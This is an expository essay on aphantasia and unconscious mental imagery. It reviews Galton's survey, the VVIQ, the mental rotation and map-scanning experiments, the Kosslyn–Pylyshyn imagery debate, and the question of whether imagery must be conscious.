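# Mental imagery without the experience of imagery, and what it shows about representation and experience

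## The question and the notions it uses

Mental imagery is what people usually mean when they speak of seeing something in the mind's eye or having a tune in their head. It occurs in remembering, planning, daydreaming and dreams. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what it is and how far thinking depends on it. Much of the recent argument concerns people who say they have no mental imagery.

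Counting the windows of a home from memory brings out the difference. Suppose two flatmates do this and both correctly answer five. One reports that she went from room to room in her mind and saw each window. The other reports that he saw nothing and simply knew. Real people also give the second answer. The neurologist Adam Zeman (2019), in *The Eye's Mind*, quotes someone who also counted five: "I remember them but I don't see them." Another person told him of flying through the house and checking every room for the "idea" of a window, and insisted that this was not an image. Digard, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible variations*, included the same task in an online survey of 6,436 people, all of whom already thought their own imagery unusually faint or unusually vivid. Respondents with little or no imagery were more likely than the rest to count by some non-visual means.

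The flatmate who sees nothing may know about his windows much as he knows the date of his birthday, without using a picture. Or something in him may do what a picture does in her, without his experiencing it. The second possibility raises the question of whether a mind can form and use imagery without experiencing it, and what the answer would mean for theories of how representation and experience are related.

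### Galton's breakfast table

Francis Galton, a Victorian pioneer of statistics, met the same puzzle in *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880). He asked his correspondents to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning and to consider the picture in their mind's eye. He wanted to know how bright and sharply defined it was, and whether the colours of the china, toast and mustard were distinct and natural. He began with friends in the sciences because he expected accurate answers from them, but most of them said they had no idea what he was talking about. One wrote that he could call his memory of a scene a "mental image" only as a figure of speech, because he no more saw it than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles he can recite. People Galton met in general society said they did see such images, and the more he pretended to doubt them, the surer he became that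 they meant it.

This is puzzling because men who said they had no mental pictures could still, Galton reported, "give life-like descriptions of what they have seen", and some painted well enough for the Royal Academy. He guessed that other ways of thinking, mostly connected with the sense of movement, had replaced the missing pictures.

He then ranked the replies of 100 men from the most vivid to the least. The man at the top described his image as "brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The man at the bottom wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." The man ranked 98th had no mental pictures but remembered how the furniture looked in a room and where a word stood on a page. The 95th could not visualise, but he had drawn people and places days or weeks after seeing them, correcting the drawings by trial and error. The 89th had a dim image but listed split herrings, broiled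 chickens and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers.

Galton also concluded that scientists as a class have feeble imagery, but his own returns give this little support. At least half of the hundred were distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and the man in the middle of the ranking had a "fairly clear" image. Galton admitted that the sample was not representative. It is safer to conclude that a few careful people denied having images but still described the scene. The philosopher Alexander Bain remarked even at the time that nobody needed to be told that people vary. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, agrees with Bain and says the puzzle is instead that people who deny having imagery perform normally on tasks that seem to need it.

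### Representation and experience

A representation stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank, and a stuck gauge misrepresents it. The content of a representation is the way it represents things as being. If one person writes in English that the flat has five windows and another writes the same thing in French, their notes have the same content. A floor plan of the flat could also have this content, but in a different format. Both flatmates represent their home as having five windows, so they do not differ in that piece of content.

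The word "imagery" is harder, because researchers use it for two things. Zeman's review of the field, *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (2024), defines it as the experience of the sensory properties of things in their absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* prefers a definition now usual in psychology and neuroscience, on which imagery is perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger, and which may or may not come with any experience. The question about the windows is very hard to state with one word for both, so it helps to have two words.

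*Imagery experience* is the conscious, perception-like experience that people report when they visualise something or hear a tune in their head. An *imagistic representation* is an internal state that represents something in the way perception does, whether or not anybody experiences it. Suppose a friend phones and, as you listen with your eyes closed, your visual system forms a representation of her face. You may then see her face in your mind's eye. If you don't, you have *unconscious imagery*, which is an imagistic representation that no matching stimulus caused and that you do not experience. The condition about the stimulus distinguishes unconscious imagery from unconscious perception, in which the thing represented is in front of you but you fail to notice it.

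"Conscious" is also ambiguous, and the usual way to clarify it is with a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in the 1990s. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when you taste coffee. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, for report and for the control of action. If you know that you locked the front door this morning, you can say that you did, infer that nobody has walked in, and carry on to work, all without any particular feeling. The two kinds of consciousness usually occur together, as when a toothache hurts and you can tell the dentist about it. Philosophers disagree about whether one ever occurs without the other.

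The flatmate who sees nothing in his mind's eye still has access to information about the windows. He can report how many there are, say which room has two, and order the right number of blinds, but he denies the phenomenal part. His access to these facts doesn't show that he has access to an image of the windows. He might have a picture-like state whose content he can consult directly, even though it doesn't look like anything to him. Or he might have a picture-like state that he cannot consult, and that only passes its result, "five", to the rest of his mind. Either would count as unconscious imagery as defined above, but they are rather different hypotheses.

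Some imagery is voluntary, as when you decide to picture an apple, but much of it is involuntary, including the imagery in dreams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives flashbacks and earworms as examples of involuntary imagery and uses them to distinguish imagery from imagination, which is typically voluntary. Zeman's review puts the images that come while reading a novel somewhere in between, which seems right, because the reader opens the book deliberately but the images then come on their own.

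People can have imagery in senses other than vision. They imagine the sound of distant thunder, the feel of velvet or the exertion of running for a bus. Someone can lack imagery in one sense and have it in another, so a person who sees nothing when he thinks of a concert may still hear the orchestra. Most of the research is about vision, and a finding about missing visual images need not apply to imagined sounds.

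### Aphantasia

For more than a century after Galton, psychologists paid little attention to the lifelong absence of imagery. Interest returned with the case of a patient known as MX, which Zeman and several colleagues published in 2010. MX was a 65-year-old retired building inspector who could no longer summon images after a procedure on the arteries of his heart. (Accounts differ on when he came to Zeman. The science journalist Carl Zimmer (2015) gives 2005, while Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness* (2026) dates the start of Zeman's work to 2003.) In the scanner, the usual brain regions became active when MX looked at famous faces. Zimmer reports that when MX read the names and tried to picture the faces, none of the face-recognition regions became active. Yet MX could give the colour of Tony Blair's eyes and name the letters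 of the alphabet that have low-hanging tails.

Zimmer had written about MX in a popular magazine, and more than twenty readers recognised themselves in the article, except that, unlike MX, they had never had mental images. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015), in *Lives without imagery*, sent questionnaires to this group and reported on 21 people. They named the condition aphantasia, after *phantasia*, Aristotle's term for the power by which an image comes before the mind. Twelve of the 21 reported no voluntary visual imagery, and the other nine reported very little. Nineteen were men, which may reflect who reads science magazines. When asked to count the windows in their homes, they drew on what they called "knowledge", "memory" or "subvisual" models. According to Zimmer, 14 of them managed the count.

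Involuntary imagery was common in the same group. Ten of the 21 had flashes of it while awake, and 17 had it in dreams. Ten of the 11 people who reported no image at all on the questionnaire had involuntary images. Many of these people therefore know from their own experience what a mental picture is like but cannot call one up at will. In the much larger survey by Digard and colleagues, about 61% of those with the lowest possible imagery score dreamt with images, against more than 98% of those with very vivid imagery. About 46% of the lowest scorers reported faint or absent imagery in every sense, which the researchers call global aphantasia. Others had faint or absent imagery in several senses but not all ("multisensory" aphantasia), or in vision alone.

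With so much variety, definitions of aphantasia have drifted. The 2015 paper applied the word to reduced or absent *voluntary* imagery. Zeman's 2024 review defines it as the absence or near-absence of conscious *wakeful* imagery, in vision or in other senses. A person who cannot picture a sunrise on request but often has flashes of old scenes during the day fits the first definition and arguably not the second. The philosopher Andrea Blomkvist complains of a "confusion of tongues" in the field. The most useful short definition is the absence or near-absence of reported voluntary imagery experience, usually visual. It includes "reported" because researchers start from people's reports.

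They mostly collect that report with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, or VVIQ, which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. It descends from Galton's breakfast-table questionnaire through a 150-item questionnaire of 1909, which covered all the senses, and a shortened version of 1967. The VVIQ has 16 items in four groups, each about one scene. For an item such as a rising sun, people consider whatever picture comes to mind and rate it from 1 to 5. The lowest rating, in the wording Phillips gives, is "No image at all, you only 'know' that you are thinking of the object". A rating of 2 means the image is "vague and dim", 3 that it is middling, 4 that it is clear and fairly vivid, and 5 that it is as vivid as ordinary sight.

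Totals run from 16 to 80, and the average in large samples is around 55 to 60. Marks's original scale ran the other way, with high numbers for faint images, so scores in older papers may be reversed. Researchers disagree about whether a single vividness scale can capture how imagery varies between people.

A total of 16 is unambiguous, because it means no image on any item. Above that, as Phillips documents, researchers disagree about where aphantasia stops. The 2015 paper counted scores up to 30. Another group extended this to 32, because one participant in the 2015 study who identified as aphantasic had scored 32. Later studies have used cutoffs of 23 and 25. The choice matters because someone who answers "vague and dim" sixteen times scores 32, and so does someone with four perfectly vivid images and twelve blanks. For the question whether people can have imagery without experiencing it,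 a participant with faint images is a much weaker case than one with none, and studies that pool the two need to be read with that in mind.

Estimates of the prevalence of aphantasia also depend on the cut-off. Zeman's review puts about 1% of people at the lowest possible score and between 2% and 6% at 32 or below. Digard and colleagues cite a community sample of 1,288 people in which 0.7% scored 16 and another 2.6% scored between 17 and 23. Phillips gives a range of 1–4% but warns that it depends heavily on whether researchers ask only about vision, whether they go by a score or by what people call themselves, and whether they require a complete absence of imagery. The figure of about 4% often given in the press includes people whose imagery is weak rather than absent.

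### Three questions

It is easy to slide between asking whether unexperienced imagery is conceivable, whether it occurs in people, and what its occurrence would show.

Whether imagery without experience is conceivable depends on what imagery is. Some philosophers build consciousness into the definition, which makes an image that nobody experiences a contradiction, like an unfelt itch. Others define imagery by what it represents and how it arises, which allows for images that nobody experiences. Brain scans will not settle this disagreement. Somebody who holds that imagery is conscious by definition can still wonder whether the flatmate who saw nothing used some perception-like state to count, but will want another name for that state.

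A correct count of the windows is not enough to show that imagery occurs without being experienced. The flatmate might have used a picture-like state that he did not experience, or he might have relied only on factual knowledge. According to Zeman's review, it is unclear which of these explains the correct answers that people with aphantasia give on such tasks. He might also have had an experience much like his flatmate's and described it differently. Similarly, Galton's correspondent with the thousand lines of Sophocles may have had a poor mind's eye, or may only have used the verb "to see" strictly. Purkart, Delem and colleagues, in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, point out that most studies of aphantasia rely on subjective reports, which leaves open whether mental images can exist without reaching consciousness.

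Suppose researchers established that the flatmate counts his windows with a picture-like state that he never experiences. His mind would then represent something in the way perception does, but without the experience that usually comes with it. This would not prove that representation is independent of experience, because he is a conscious person who sees his windows when he walks through the flat, and perhaps he can form the unexperienced state only because he once had those experiences. His case would not settle whether a being that had never experienced anything could represent windows at all. If it turned out instead that everyone with aphantasia counts by plain knowledge, without unconscious images, such images would still be possible, and other people might have them.

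## What makes a representation an image

To find out whether the flatmate who sees nothing counts his windows with a picture-like state, a researcher needs to distinguish such a state from a description without relying on anyone reporting a picture. From the early 1970s, cognitive scientists spent some thirty years debating whether people who visualise something use a representation that works like a picture or one that works like a set of sentences. They called this dispute about format the imagery debate. For most of that time, they based their arguments on how long people took to answer questions.

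### Turning objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted a solid made of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same solid, usually in different orientations. In the other half, the two solids were mirror images, like a left and a right glove. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes. Each judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions.

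The "different" solids were mirror images so that subjects would have to compare whole shapes. If the solids had differed in the length of one arm, say, a subject could have answered by checking only that arm.

Subjects answered correctly 96.8% of the time. When two matching solids had the same orientation, subjects took about one second to answer. Their times rose in a straight line with the angle between the solids, and at 180° individual subjects averaged between four and six seconds. Times were about the same whether one drawing was the other turned on the page or showed the solid turned in depth, which changes the drawing itself. If subjects had been comparing flat patterns of lines, they should have found the turns in depth harder. All of them said that they imagined one solid turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could turn it only up to a certain speed.

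The speed can be worked out from the times. Take a subject who needs 1 second at 0° and 4 seconds at 180°. The 1 second at 0° covers everything except turning, such as looking at the drawings and pulling the lever. The other 3 seconds go with 180 degrees of difference, so each degree costs 3/180 of a second, or 1/60, and the subject turns the solid at 60° per second. If T is the time in seconds and θ the angle in degrees,

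T = 1 + θ/60

which predicts 2.5 seconds at 90°. Someone who takes 6 seconds at 180° spends 5/180 of a second on each degree, which gives only 36° per second. Shepard and Metzler's own average was roughly 60° per second. In Emory University's *Mental Rotation*, an exercise based on the experiment, students read the slope and intercept of the same kind of line and have to explain why they can use only the "same" pairs. The reason is that no rotation lines a solid up with its mirror image, so a "different" pair has no angle to plot.

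Each extra degree adds about the same amount of time, but the slope is a speed only if something is turning, and there are other possible explanations. Two psychologists who tracked people's eyes during a version of the task argued that the extra time was spent looking back and forth between the drawings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, later experiments weakened this explanation. Lynn Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or back to front. Times still rose with the tilt, though less linearly, even though there was no second drawing to look at. People blind from birth show the effect too, presumably by imagining how an object feels or how they would move it. The rise in times is therefore well established, but it is not specific to visual images.

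### Scanning a map

Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist at Harvard, looked for a similar effect of distance. In 1973 he had found that people who pictured a speedboat took longer to get from the motor to the anchor, at the far end, than to the porthole in between. But there were also more parts of the boat between the motor and the anchor. Someone going through a memorised list of parts in order, such as motor, rear deck and cabin, would also take longer to reach the anchor, and would not need a picture.

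In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) tried to separate two possible influences on the time people take to scan a mental image: the distance scanned and the number of things on the way. With rows of letters, people took longer to scan greater distances even when the number of letters in between was the same. The researchers then drew a map of an imaginary island with seven places on it, including a hut, a tree and a well. Each of the 21 pairs of places was a different distance apart. Eleven students practised until they could draw every location to within 0.64 cm. They then pictured the map without seeing it, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If the second place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The average times rose with the distance on the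 map, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

Another 11 students learned the same map and also began by focusing on one place, but they only had to say as fast as possible whether the second place was on the map, and did not have to consult their image. They answered faster, and distance made practically no difference (a correlation of 0.09). Kosslyn and his colleagues concluded that distance matters only when people scan an image. They argued that if the earlier times had come from going through an abstract list, distance should have mattered here too. In a last experiment, students pictured a face, focused on its mouth and then glanced up at the eyes. They generally took longer when they had pictured the face larger.

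### The same island as a grid and as a list

Kosslyn and colleagues say in a footnote that mental images are not objects and have no physical size, and they call them "quasi-pictorial" for that reason. Kosslyn gave a fuller definition in a 1994 book, which his main opponent, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002), quotes at length in *Mental imagery: In search of a theory*. On this definition, each part of a picture-like (or "depictive") representation stands for a part of the object, and the spatial relations among the parts of the representation correspond to those among the parts of the object. The representation can lie in a *functional space* instead of on a physical surface. Positions in a functional space count as near or far because of how other processes read them. For example, two cells of a computer array can count as neighbours even if they are stored far apart in the machine's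 memory. The computer model of imagery in Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) had a display of this sort.

A small piece of the island shows what the definition amounts to. Let H be the hut, T the tree, W the well and a dot empty ground, with 100 metres between neighbouring positions. As an array, the scene is:

```
H  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
T  .  .  W
```

As a list of sentences, it is: "The hut is 300 metres north of the tree. The well is 300 metres east of the tree."

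Anyone who can read the array and the list learns the same facts from each about where the three places are. But covering the right half of the array leaves an array of the western half of the island, while covering the right half of the list's first sentence leaves "The hut is 300", which doesn't represent any part of the island. The array also has cells for the empty ground, which the list leaves out. It contains the direction from the well to the hut, which a reader of the list has to work out from two sentences. A list can put the hut "north of the tree" without giving a distance, whereas H has to go in a particular cell of the array, which fixes the distance.

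The most important difference for the experiments is how time depends on distance. A process that moves through the array one cell at a time takes three steps from the tree to the hut and would take six if the hut were twice as far away, whereas reading "600 metres" takes no longer than reading "300 metres". The map times are what one would expect if people scan something like the array.

### Tacit knowledge

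Pylyshyn thought we should expect the same times whatever the format. His argument depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people can use without being able to put it into words, such as a native speaker's knowledge of grammar.

1. When people imagine something, they simulate what it would be like to see it.
2. They know tacitly that looking across a real map takes longer when the places are further apart.
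3. So if an experimenter asks them to scan an imagined map, they will take longer over longer distances.
4. They can do this with any representation that records the distances, and a list of sentences can do that.
5. The times are therefore no evidence that the representation is like a picture.

Pylyshyn compares mental scanning to a box that gives out short and long pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses spell English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the rule that *i* goes before *e* except after *c*, not from the box's wiring. If English spelling were different, the same box would produce a different pattern. Similarly, he says, scanning times may come from what people know about looking at maps, and would then show nothing about how the imagery system works.

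To tell the two explanations apart, Pylyshyn asks whether a result is *cognitively penetrable*, meaning that it changes in a sensible way when people's beliefs or understanding of the task change. A fixed feature of the imagery system should not change like that. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon let people operate a real map on which switching on one light instantly turned off another. These people then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. The distance between the lights did not affect their response times. Pylyshyn's point is that people can scan their image or jump around it as they please, so he sees the objection that nobody had asked them to scan as support for his view. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, then on a second, and gave the compass direction from the second to the first. Distance again had no effect, even though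 they had to get to the second place to answer.

This seriously weakens the map experiment as evidence of format. Even the results from the students who only had to verify that a place was on the map become ambiguous. Kosslyn thought they showed no effect of distance because they were not using their images, but on Pylyshyn's view they showed none because nobody had asked them to act out a scan. Kosslyn also can't rebut Pylyshyn by pointing out that none of his subjects guessed what he was testing. Pylyshyn claims that they knew what looking at a map is like, and they could know this without knowing what the experimenter wanted.

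An array, however, allows jumps as well as scanning. A computer can fetch any cell directly, and a person looking at a paper map can shift attention without following a line across it. So the lights and compass experiments don't show that people store the map as sentences. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later gave Kosslyn's side some support by finding that people's scanning rates in imagery tasks correlated highly with their scanning rates in perceptual ones. To explain this by tacit knowledge, one has to suppose that people know roughly how fast they themselves scan. They may know this from a lifetime of looking at things, but it is more than knowing that scanning further takes longer.

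Mental rotation is harder for Pylyshyn to explain than scanning, and his view of it seems to have changed. Pylyshyn (1981) argued that changes in the instructions and the task could alter both, so both were cognitively penetrable. By 2002 he called the rotation effect robust and "probably not cognitively penetrable", and no longer offered a simple explanation from tacit knowledge. He suggested instead that, because working memory is limited, people compute how a figure would look one small change of angle at a time. A larger angle would take more steps, even if the representation were a structured description in which nothing turns. He also had evidence that people do not rotate a rigid picture as a whole. In his own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and on what people had to do with it afterwards. If this is right, rotation times are no better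 evidence than scanning times for a picture-like format, though for a different reason.

### From functional space to the brain

Pylyshyn has a different objection, which is that functional space does not by itself explain scanning times. A program can go from one cell of a computer's array to another without passing through the cells in between. Someone who models scanning with an array therefore has to add a rule to move one cell at a time, and could equally have added a rule to jump. With the right rule the model fits the times, but the fit comes from the rule rather than the array, and one could add a similar rule to a list of sentences. Moving something across a real surface, however, does require going through the places in between. Pylyshyn concludes that the picture theory explains something only if images are laid out in real space somewhere in the brain.

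Kosslyn partly accepted the challenge. In *Mental imagery doesn't work like that* (2002), he and two colleagues replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that knowledge about the brain is crucial for settling the debate. A year later, in *Mental imagery: against the nihilistic hypothesis*, Kosslyn, Ganis and Thompson based their theory on facts about the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, which contains the early visual cortex. This cortex is *retinotopic*, meaning that neighbouring points on the retina mostly send their signals to neighbouring points on the cortex. When you look at a triangle, a roughly triangular pattern of activity appears there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kosslyn and others in which a roughly triangular pattern also appears when people only visualise a triangle.

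The encyclopedia counts this as a clear case of picture-like format by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's criterion, "representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes". A mercury thermometer meets the criterion because a taller column stands for a higher temperature, while a digital display does not, because "30" is no taller than "20". In the visual cortex, distance across the tissue would stand for distance across the scene.

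Tacit knowledge doesn't easily explain such a pattern. People may know how long it takes to look across a map, but they don't know what shape of activity to produce at the back of the brain. Pylyshyn answered that even if all the findings were true, it would not follow that images are picture-like. A spatial pattern could be present in the cortex without functioning as a picture in thought. It would function as one only if the processes that answer questions about the triangle used its layout, and a brain scan that finds the pattern doesn't show whether they do. He also pointed out that what people visualise is often less definite than any picture. For example, someone can imagine a letter B without settling its colour, texture or the direction of the light.

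That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a picture can be indefinite too. A pencil sketch leaves colour unspecified, and an array of outlines with no entry for colour is still an array. But Pylyshyn is right that the layout has to play some part in how the representation works. Researchers also dispute how far imagery depends on the early visual cortex.

### Picture-like experience and picture-like representation

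Both sides accepted that people have imagery experiences. Pylyshyn agreed that people doing Shepard and Metzler's task experience rotating the figure, and he was happy to call this "mental rotation". But he denied that the experience shows what kind of representation they use. He argued that when people say an image of a table looks like a table, they only mean that having the image is like seeing a table, which would be true whatever was going on in their heads. In ordinary vision, we seem to take in a detailed panorama at a glance, yet people often fail to notice a large difference in the middle of a picture when experimenters alternate two versions of it. If the experience of seeing is such a poor guide to the information we have taken in, we should not expect the experience of imagining to be a better one.

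His provisional view was that imagery uses the same form of representation as any other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he did not really believe this, but he thought nobody had yet said clearly how else images are special.

Kosslyn was cautious about introspection as well. Some of his students said that they had to slow down in one corner of the map where four places were close together, but there was no sign of this in their times. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that one should take people's interpretations of their own introspections "with a grain of salt". In *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, Borst and Kosslyn later described mental images by their origin in stored information rather than by what it is like to have them.

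Introspection may still have influenced which view theorists favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey of philosophers and psychologists, published in 2003, in which those with more vivid imagery were more likely to favour the picture-like view over the sentence-like one. Galton's scientists had also tended to assume that other people's minds were like their own.

Ned Block's *Mental Pictures and Cognitive Science* (1983), written in the middle of the debate, calls the two sides pictorialism and descriptionalism. Pictorialism holds that the internal representations in imagery represent as pictures do, and descriptionalism that they represent more as strings of words do. Neither view is about what imagining is like. In *Assignment 7*, an exercise for his philosophy students, Block asks them to distinguish pictorialism from a thesis he calls *overlap*, that imagery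 and perception share both neural mechanisms and phenomenology (what it is like to have them). Overlap could be true even if pictorialism is false, because visualising a window might feel like seeing one and use the same parts of the brain while both depended on descriptions.

So there are four possibilities for a person counting windows from memory.

| | The representation is like a picture | The representation is like a description |
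|---|---|---|
| **The person has a picture-like experience** | Kosslyn's account of visualising | Pylyshyn's provisional account of visualising |
| **The person has no such experience** | Unconscious imagery in a picture-like format | Plain factual knowledge, or unconscious imagery if perception also uses descriptions |

Imagistic representations work the way perception does, which need not be the way a picture does. If perception turned out to use descriptions, an unexperienced state of the same kind would still be unconscious imagery, though nothing in it would be like a picture. Most of the philosophers and scientists who argue about unconscious imagery assume that perception is at least partly picture-like. The retinotopic cortex gives them some reason to assume this, but does not prove it.

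### Testing for a picture nobody reports

The map experiment does little to help tell the two boxes in the bottom row apart. It begins by asking people to picture the map, which a person with aphantasia may not know how to do. It also relied on people's reports of what they had done, since Kosslyn and colleagues excluded anyone who said they had followed the imagery instructions less than 75% of the time. A researcher can't use resemblance to tell the boxes apart either, because only the person who has an image can say whether it looks like a table.

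The rotation task is better in this respect, because Shepard and Metzler never told anybody to form an image. Jorge Morales reports in *What Is Mental Imagery Good For* that people with aphantasia can do the task too. Shepard and Metzler asked only about shape, but people took longer when the solids differed more in orientation, although orientation had no bearing on the answer. This counts against at least one kind of description. If you stored each solid as a route through its cubes (three along, turn left, two more, turn up), the route would be the same whichever way the solid faced, so once you had two routes, comparing them should take no longer at 180° than at 0°. The rising times suggest that people represent orientation along with shape, as Kosslyn's definition requires of a picture-like representation. But a description can include orientation too, and Pylyshyn's subjects, who update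 their descriptions a few degrees at a time, would show the same rise in times.

Researchers can learn more by varying what people believe about the task. If people still take longer to respond at greater distances or angles when the answer does not depend on distance or angle, when nobody has mentioned images, and when different groups differ in what they think they should be doing, then they are probably not acting out what they know about seeing. Pylyshyn warned that passing such a test is not enough, since some beliefs are hard to change and a stable effect may come from memory or vision rather than imagery.

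The parts of an image also represent parts of a scene. Tearing the corner off a photograph removes whatever was shown there, while crossing out a sentence in a description removes a fact that could be about anything. Suppose that disrupting one small patch of the visual cortex made a person worse at answering questions about one region of a remembered room, whether the questions were about windows, lamps or doors, but didn't affect their answers about the rest of the room. That would be good evidence that the cortex holds a layout of the room and that the person uses it to answer, and the researcher wouldn't have to ask whether the room looked like anything to them. It is easier to find a pattern in the cortex with the right shape, and researchers can look for one in people who say they see nothing, but finding one doesn't by itself show that those people use it.

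## Whether imagery is conscious by definition

Suppose researchers found a representation of the flat's layout in the visual cortex of the flatmate who sees nothing in his mind's eye, and showed that he used it to count his windows. Philosophers who define imagery as an experience would still say he has no imagery. They could agree with everyone else about what goes on in his head, so we should ask how much of the disagreement is about the word "imagery".

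### An experience or a kind of processing

When psychologists took up the term "mental imagery" in the late nineteenth century, they used it to mean an experience. By that definition, the men who told Galton that they could not see their breakfast tables in their minds had no images of them, however well they could describe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Richardson in 1969 and Peter Kung in 2010 also made consciousness part of the definition. Some scientists still define imagery this way. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* (2026), a review of brain-imaging studies, describes it as the ability to generate and manipulate "quasi-perceptual visual experiences".

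The philosopher Bence Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, instead defines mental imagery as processing in the early sensory cortices that sensory input does not trigger directly. He complains that philosophers of mind, including Amy Kind, have consistently taken imagery to be conscious. He borrows from neuroscientists the idea that the early visual cortex works like a blackboard. Light on the retina automatically leaves a copy of its pattern there, but other processes can draw on the board too, and Nanay uses "mental imagery" as an umbrella term for these. His definition leaves open whether the person experiences the imagery.

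The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the word "directly" with three examples. If you close your eyes and visualise an apple, no sensory input triggers the processing. If a friend's voice on the phone calls up a representation of her face, the input that triggers the visual processing comes through hearing. And if a blank sheet of paper covers the middle of what you are looking at, input from around the edges may lead your visual system to represent something in the middle. All three count as imagery on this definition.

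Nanay says that his definition captures the spirit of earlier ones, including one from a review of the field, which he quotes as "representations … of sensory information without a direct external stimulus". The encyclopedia's entry, which Nanay also wrote, omits the same words. In the review, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications*, the omitted words are "and the accompanying experience". The full definition therefore treats imagery as a representation together with an experience, and doesn't support the idea that imagery can be unconscious. Nanay has a stronger argument when he points out that scientists are inconsistent, and that the same authors sometimes treat imagery as a representation that could be unconscious and sometimes as an experience.

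The two definitions are also closer than you would expect from the argument between their supporters. In the manuscript of his paper, Nanay cites a page by the philosopher Gregory Currie as an example of the view that imagery is necessarily conscious. The encyclopedia quotes the same page as coming close to Nanay's definition, because Currie describes imagery as the visual system "driven off-line, disconnected from its normal sensory inputs". These readings could both be right, because someone can hold that imagery is the visual system running without its usual input and also that people always experience it. So those who define imagery as an experience can accept everything Nanay says about where images come from.

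### How much of the dispute is about words

One could keep both notions under different names. In 1970 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished "imagery as an experience" from "imagery as a process". According to Phillips, Neisser did so partly because of an experiment in which people's memory for geometric patterns was unrelated to how vivid they said their imagery was. Phillips drew much the same distinction, between experiential and representational imagery, in *Lack of imagination* (2014). "Imagery experience" and "imagistic representation" are other names for the same pair.

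In the abstract of his 2012 draft of *Lack of Imagination*, Phillips used the distinction to propose that everybody has non-conscious imagery and uses it for imagery tasks, while only some people also have conscious imagery. He was responding to theorists who thought that if people who deny having images do as well on these tasks as everyone else, then either the denials are mistaken or imagery does nothing useful. In the online discussion of the draft, he said he was making only the limited, conditional point that if reports and performance really are unrelated, one can still believe the reports and think that imagery has a function.

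Having two terms removes part of the dispute, because a philosopher who defines imagery as an experience can accept unexperienced imagistic representations if she doesn't have to call them images. *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate* (Brogaard and Gatzia 2017) defines mental imagery as a conscious representation, yet Nanay cites the paper for the claim that the imagery that guides action is typically unconscious. In the discussion of Phillips's draft, the philosopher Mark Sprevak suggested that "unconscious imagery" sounds odd only because the word "imagery" connotes consciousness. He thought it wouldn't sound odd to speak of manipulating visual data unconsciously.

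According to the encyclopedia, "mental imagery" is a technical term with no ordinary meaning to respect, so theorists should use it in whatever way best helps explain how the mind works. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning can also support using the term for the experience, since a theorist who wants to explain why people differ in what they experience will find a word for it useful.

Agreeing on a definition of imagery would leave some factual questions open. Two zoologists may agree about every fact of whale anatomy and disagree only about whether to call whales fish, but their choice of word doesn't determine whether whales have gills. Similarly, no definition of imagery determines whether unexperienced imagistic representations occur, or whether they resemble experienced ones closely enough for one theory to explain both. A philosopher could also hold that a representation must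 be experienced to represent a window in the way vision does, but that would be a theory of representation, and she would need to argue for it.

### Parity with perception

Nanay's first argument starts from perception. If an experimenter flashes a picture very briefly, or masks it by immediately showing another pattern in its place, people may say they saw nothing and yet act in ways that depend on what the picture showed. Many psychologists conclude that people perceive some things unconsciously. Nanay defines imagery as the same sort of processing with a different trigger. He argues that if the processing can be unconscious when light on the retina triggers it, it would be "completely ad hoc" to insist that it must be conscious when something else does.

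The argument uses the definition as a premise, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects the definition. But it does give anyone who accepts unconscious perception a reason to think that unexperienced imagistic representations are not very strange.

Some psychologists and philosophers don't accept unconscious perception. People who glimpse something that might have been a face may well say they didn't see one, because they don't want to claim more than they are sure of. Psychologists call this a conservative response bias, and it can make a faint experience look like none. Phillips argues that even people with blindsight may have severely degraded conscious vision that they don't report. These people have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can still use information about what is there. Nanay concedes that if such doubts are right, they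 also undermine his arguments from neglect and from priming. He thinks his argument from aphantasia is unaffected because it doesn't rely on unconscious perception, but Phillips expects people to be just as cautious when they report imagery.

Another possible objection is that imagining is something we do, whereas perceiving a masked picture just happens to us. When Nanay recommended the comparison with perception to Phillips in the 2012 discussion, Phillips found the basic idea compelling but remarked that the active nature of imagining might give people a reason to resist it. It is a little odd to suppose that you could visualise an apple on purpose without being able to tell whether you had. The objection has some force for the flatmate, who set out to count his windows, but none for flashbacks and earworms, which are also involuntary.

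Testing for unconscious imagery also differs in practice from testing for unconscious perception. An experimenter who masks a picture knows the picture was there because she presented it, and she only has to find out whether anyone experienced it. Researchers can't put a mental image in someone's head in the same way, so if they claim that a person has an unconscious image, they also have to show that the person has the image at all.

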